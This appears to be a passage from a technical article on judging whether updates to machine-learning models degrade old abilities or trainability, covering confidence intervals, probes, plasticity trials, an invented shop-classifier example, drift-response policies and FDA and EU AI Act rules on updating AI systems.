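Failing to detect a loss is weak evidence that there is none if the test was small. Suppose an update makes 4% of 1,000 test items newly right and 4% newly wrong. With gains g, losses l and n independent items, the standard error of the net change is

√((g + l − (g − l)²) / n),

which is about 0.9 percentage points here. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 1.8 points to a gain of 1.8. A developer who can tolerate a loss of at most 1 point can't call the ability intact, although the measured change is exactly zero. That would take about 3,100 items with the same pattern. The developer should set the tolerance before seeing the results, and rare but important kinds of input need test sets of their own.

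Small losses can also add up. If each monthly update lowers the score by 0.4 points, each is within the 1-point tolerance, but the system loses 4.8 points in a year. A developer should therefore compare each new checkpoint with a fixed earlier one as well as with its predecessor. *ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for updating software that plans a car's driving, starts from a deployed checkpoint and compares checkpoints on the same scenarios. Research on continual learning more often measures forgetting from when the model finished learning a task, which can miss a loss relative to the version people were already using.

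A claim that a system is reliable covers inputs nobody has tested and updates nobody has run. Item-level results support the claim for inputs from the same source as the test items. Stress tests extend that support to the conditions the tester thought of. Representation geometry is weaker evidence, since it correlated only moderately with hidden failures in Ding and colleagues' study. A refitted probe shows that information is still linearly readable, but not that the model uses it. Only further training provides direct evidence about future updates, and only about updates similar to the one the developer tried.

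### An order for the tests

It makes sense to start with the tests that are closest to what users experience and leave the most laborious work until last:

1. Run the same items on both checkpoints, and count gains and losses separately for the old abilities, the new task and the stress tests.
2. Show both checkpoints the same reference inputs, and compare their similarity scores with a noise floor from ordinary training.
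3. For each ability or safety property that matters, test the old probe on the new checkpoint and then refit it.
4. Train copies of both checkpoints briefly on tasks like those planned for later updates, using several random seeds.
5. Look for the features or circuits responsible only where these results disagree.

The trial in step 4 is worth running even if the model has only seen more of the same kind of data. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026), language models lost plasticity even when the kind of training data stayed the same. Plasticity loss began later in a model with 27 million parameters than in one with 5 million, though both are tiny by current standards. The average size of the weights did not fully explain the plasticity loss, which is another reason to test trainability directly.

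The number of steps in a trial is arbitrary, and two checkpoints can reach the same loss at different speeds. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (2026) therefore compares the area under the loss curve:

retained plasticity = area for the base model / area after the extra training.

A value below 1 means the loss stayed higher, on average, after the extra training. The paper also fine-tuned a 0.5-billion-parameter language model on mathematics, programming and question answering in turn. Later tasks became only mildly harder to fit, so a developer who makes a few such updates may find little loss of plasticity.

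The following patterns support these verdicts, provided that the developer still needs the abilities in question and plans further training:

| Old abilities and stress tests | New task | Refitted probes | Trial of further training | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Better | Work | As fast as before | Adaptation |
| Intact | No gain | Work | As fast as before | Harmless drift, if the representations moved beyond the noise floor |
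| Worse | Any result | Work | Any result | Degradation, possibly easy to repair |
| Worse | Any result | Fail | Any result | Degradation |
| Intact | Any result | Work | Slower | Degradation of trainability |
| Intact | Any result | Fail | As fast as before | Undetermined until someone inspects the mechanism |
| Too few items to tell | Any result | Any result | As fast as before | Undetermined until someone tests more items |

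The CKA similarity score affects only one of these verdicts. It can mislead in both directions, so a low score should lead to more tests, and a high score should not be a reason to skip any.

The sixth pattern, in which the model still performs a task but no refitted probe can read the relevant property, is worth inspecting more closely. The information may have moved to another layer or taken a form that a linear probe can't read, or the model may now solve the task by a shortcut that happens to work on the test items. Ablation can show which components the answers now depend on, and the tester can then write new items on which the suspected shortcut would fail.

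### An invented example

Imagine a shop that uses an image classifier to recognise its products and updates it every month. This month's update was meant to teach it some new packaging. The developer also uses a linear probe on one layer to detect photos that include people, so that staff can delete them. All the numbers are invented:

| Measurement | Last month's checkpoint | New checkpoint | Tolerance or noise floor |
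|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on 5,000 photos of existing products | 91.0% | 91.0% | Loss of 1 point |
| Accuracy on 2,000 blurred photos | 78.2% | 78.0% | Loss of 2 points |
| Accuracy on 1,000 photos of new packaging | 84% | 88% | None set |
| Debiased CKA with last month's checkpoint | 1 | 0.88 | 0.96–0.98 |
| AUC of the frozen probe | 0.96 | 0.71 | Fall of 0.05 |
| AUC of a refitted probe | 0.96 | 0.95 | Fall of 0.05 |
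| Relative fall in loss after 200 training steps | 60% | 35% | 2 points between seeds |

On the existing products, 90 answers became right and 90 became wrong, so the confidence interval for the net change is about half a point either way, which is within the tolerance. The blurred photos had 78 gains and 82 losses, and their interval, from a loss of 1.4 points to a gain of 1.0, is also within the tolerance. The new packaging had 70 gains and 30 losses, and the net gain of 4 points is about twice the margin of error. On these results alone, the update would look like an adaptation.

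CKA has fallen well below the noise floor, so the layer has reorganised more than it does in an ordinary update. The frozen probe no longer works, but the refitted one almost matches the original, so the layer still represents whether a photo includes people. These two probe results are compatible with harmless drift in the classifier, but the shop's monitor will miss photos of people unless the developer replaces the old probe before release.

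The result is different in the trial, where the developer trains copies of both checkpoints on products due to arrive next month. The loss starts at 1.20 for both, but falls to 0.48 for last month's checkpoint and only to 0.78 for the new one. If the average loss over the trial is 0.72 for the old checkpoint and 0.96 for the new one, retained plasticity is 0.75. Rescaled weights alone can slow learning at a given step size, so the developer repeats the trial with smaller and larger steps. Suppose the new checkpoint still learns more slowly at its best step size.

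The update is then an adaptation for this month's customers, but a degradation if the system needs another update next month. CKA also fell, but a harmless reorganisation could have lowered it just as much, so the drop is not enough to identify this problem.

The developer could release the new checkpoint with a refitted probe but start next month's training from last month's checkpoint, or from a new network trained on all the data. Dohare and colleagues describe work by Ash and Adams in which networks first trained on part of a dataset could end up performing much worse than networks trained on all of it from the start. Training a new network may therefore be worth the extra computing.

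### When the test set changes too

The example assumes that the developer can keep using the same photos. In medicine, patients and equipment change, so test sets must change too, and a higher score may only mean that the new test set is easier. *Learning, Potential, and Retention* (Burgon, Sahiner and colleagues, 2026) proposes three measurements to separate the effects of changes in the model from those of changes in the test set. The researchers work at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but their paper is research, not agency policy.

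Let S(M|D) be the performance of model M on dataset D, and let V number the updates. The first two measurements are

learning = S(M_V | D_V) − S(M_(V−1) | D_V)

potential = S(M_(V−1) | D_(V−1)) − S(M_(V−1) | D_V).

Learning compares the new and old models on the new data. Potential is how much the old model's performance drops when it moves from the old data to the new, so it measures how much harder the new data are for a model that hasn't adapted. Subtracting one from the other gives

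learning − potential = S(M_V | D_V) − S(M_(V−1) | D_(V−1)),

which is the change in performance that a developer would normally report. Burgon and colleagues illustrate the difference with two systems whose performance rises from 0.6 to 0.8. In one, the new model does no better than the old one on the new data, so learning is 0 and potential is −0.2. The test simply became easier. In the other, learning is 0.2 and potential is 0, so the model improved.

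The third measurement, retention, is a weighted average of the new model's performance on all earlier datasets. The weights decline exponentially with a dataset's age, because old data may no longer represent current patients.

The scheme was tested on an X-ray classifier with an initial version and four updates, each trained on images from 1,050 patients and tested on images from 300 others. The experiments simulated changes in the patient population by gradually varying the source of the images and the type of X-ray equipment, and each was repeated 25 times.

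When one population gradually replaced another, learning closely followed potential, while performance and retention stayed fairly stable. In a repeat of the experiment, every layer except the last was frozen after the initial training. Performance gradually fell and learning never reached potential, but retention stayed fairly stable. Together, these results correctly indicated that the network couldn't adapt enough, rather than that it was forgetting. In a third experiment, the population changed twice, and potential and learning jumped each time a new population appeared. Performance was highest when potential was lowest, so the high performance was due more to easier data than to a better model.

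Learning and potential help to separate adaptation from a change in the test, but they detect poor plasticity only after harder data arrive and the model has failed to adapt. A trial of further training could detect it earlier. Retention can also hide the loss of an old ability. With the decay rate that Burgon and colleagues used, the first dataset has about 10% of the weight by the fourth update, so a 20-point fall in its score lowers retention by only about 2 points. Developers whose model still serves patients like those in the first dataset should check that score separately. All three measurements use only performance, so none shows whether the network has reorganised internally.

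### Retraining, raising an alert or rolling back

A developer still has to decide how to respond to a verdict. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) studies this choice for models that face concept drift, a change in the relationship between inputs and correct answers rather than in the network itself. The system retrains a model only if a detector has found a change, enough labelled examples have arrived, and performance has measurably fallen. If there is evidence of a change but another condition is not met, the system alerts a person and keeps the current model, which is a reasonable response to an undetermined verdict.

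Every retrained model must pass a two-stage trial before it fully replaces the old one. If it fails, the system rolls back. Faulty input data can look like concept drift, and a model retrained on them would learn the fault. So after a rollback for corrupted data, the system waits until the data recover or a time limit expires.

Sadeghian and colleagues compared this scheme with six simpler policies on 13 streams of data. They scored each policy by its number of correct predictions minus a penalty for each action it took. By default, the penalty for an alert was 5% of the penalty for retraining, and the penalty for a rollback was 20%.

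They predicted that their scheme would never do meaningfully worse than the alternatives, but it did. When the penalty for retraining was low, policies with frequent retraining did best, although the differences in rank were not statistically significant. When each retraining counted as one error, removing the trial and the rollback improved the result on 11 of the 13 streams. At higher penalties, the scheme beat three common policies at once on four streams, but only within a limited range of penalties.

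So the resources a careful procedure uses can outweigh the harm it prevents, particularly if retraining takes few resources and errors are minor. But the experiments weighted all errors equally. A developer of medical software or a driving system would weight some errors much more heavily, which could make the extra checks worthwhile.

Industrial systems can automate much of this without looking inside the model. *Autonomous Model Lifecycle Management for Digital Twin-Based Manufacturing Control* (2026) describes a controller that runs weekly in each factory. It retrains a model when performance falls below the factory's threshold, someone replaces or services equipment, or enough new data accumulate. It also compares incoming sensor readings with the training data and tests candidate models on past data before any can advance to the next stage.

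There is little evidence about how well monitoring works in practice. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources, 78 of which presented an approach or a tool. Only nine of the 78 evaluated it in live use, while 24 reported offline or controlled tests and 45 gave no formal evaluation. The reviewed systems mostly detected and reported problems automatically, but people still did much of the work of investigating and responding to them. The procedure above combines findings from separate experiments and would also need to be evaluated in live use.

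### What regulators ask for

In the United States, manufacturers of AI-based medical devices can get future updates approved in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and their likely impact. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) states that a manufacturer with an approved plan can make the changes it covers without submitting a new marketing application each time. Some changes outside the plan still require a new application.

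This guidance dates from August 2025 and follows a version from December 2024. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2024), under the earlier version manufacturers should set limits on automatic updates and state how often they expect to make them. The device should normally keep its intended use. Public summaries should describe the planned changes, the testing methods and the performance an updated device must reach.

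The FDA's summary of the 2025 guidance does not mention measurements of a model's internals. The guidance also could not require them by itself, because such documents create no legally enforceable responsibilities, according to an FDA statement quoted by the law firm Knobbe Martens. A manufacturer could still include a similarity score or a trial of further training among its validation methods, but would have to explain how the result relates to the device's safety or effectiveness.

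The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, takes a similar approach to high-risk systems, though its requirements for them take effect later than the Act itself. Article 43 requires a new conformity assessment (a check that the system meets the Act's requirements) after a "substantial modification". Article 3 defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented do not count as substantial modifications. Article 15 requires providers of such systems to reduce the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs.

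None of these three articles requires a provider to measure activations, features or the shape of the loss. Under Article 3, an unplanned reorganisation of the network would matter if it affected compliance, for instance by making the system less robust, or if it changed the system's intended purpose, but a fall in CKA alone would not be enough.

Structure is easier to measure directly when people can read the model. Insurance is heavily regulated, which makes frequent changes to pricing models difficult. *Quantifying structural stability of transparent models for general insurance pricing* (2026) proposes a metric for how much the structure of a transparent pricing model changes when an insurer retrains it from scratch on an updated dataset. Because the model is transparent, the insurer can examine the parts that changed, whereas the developer of a neural network first has to find out what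 its parts do.
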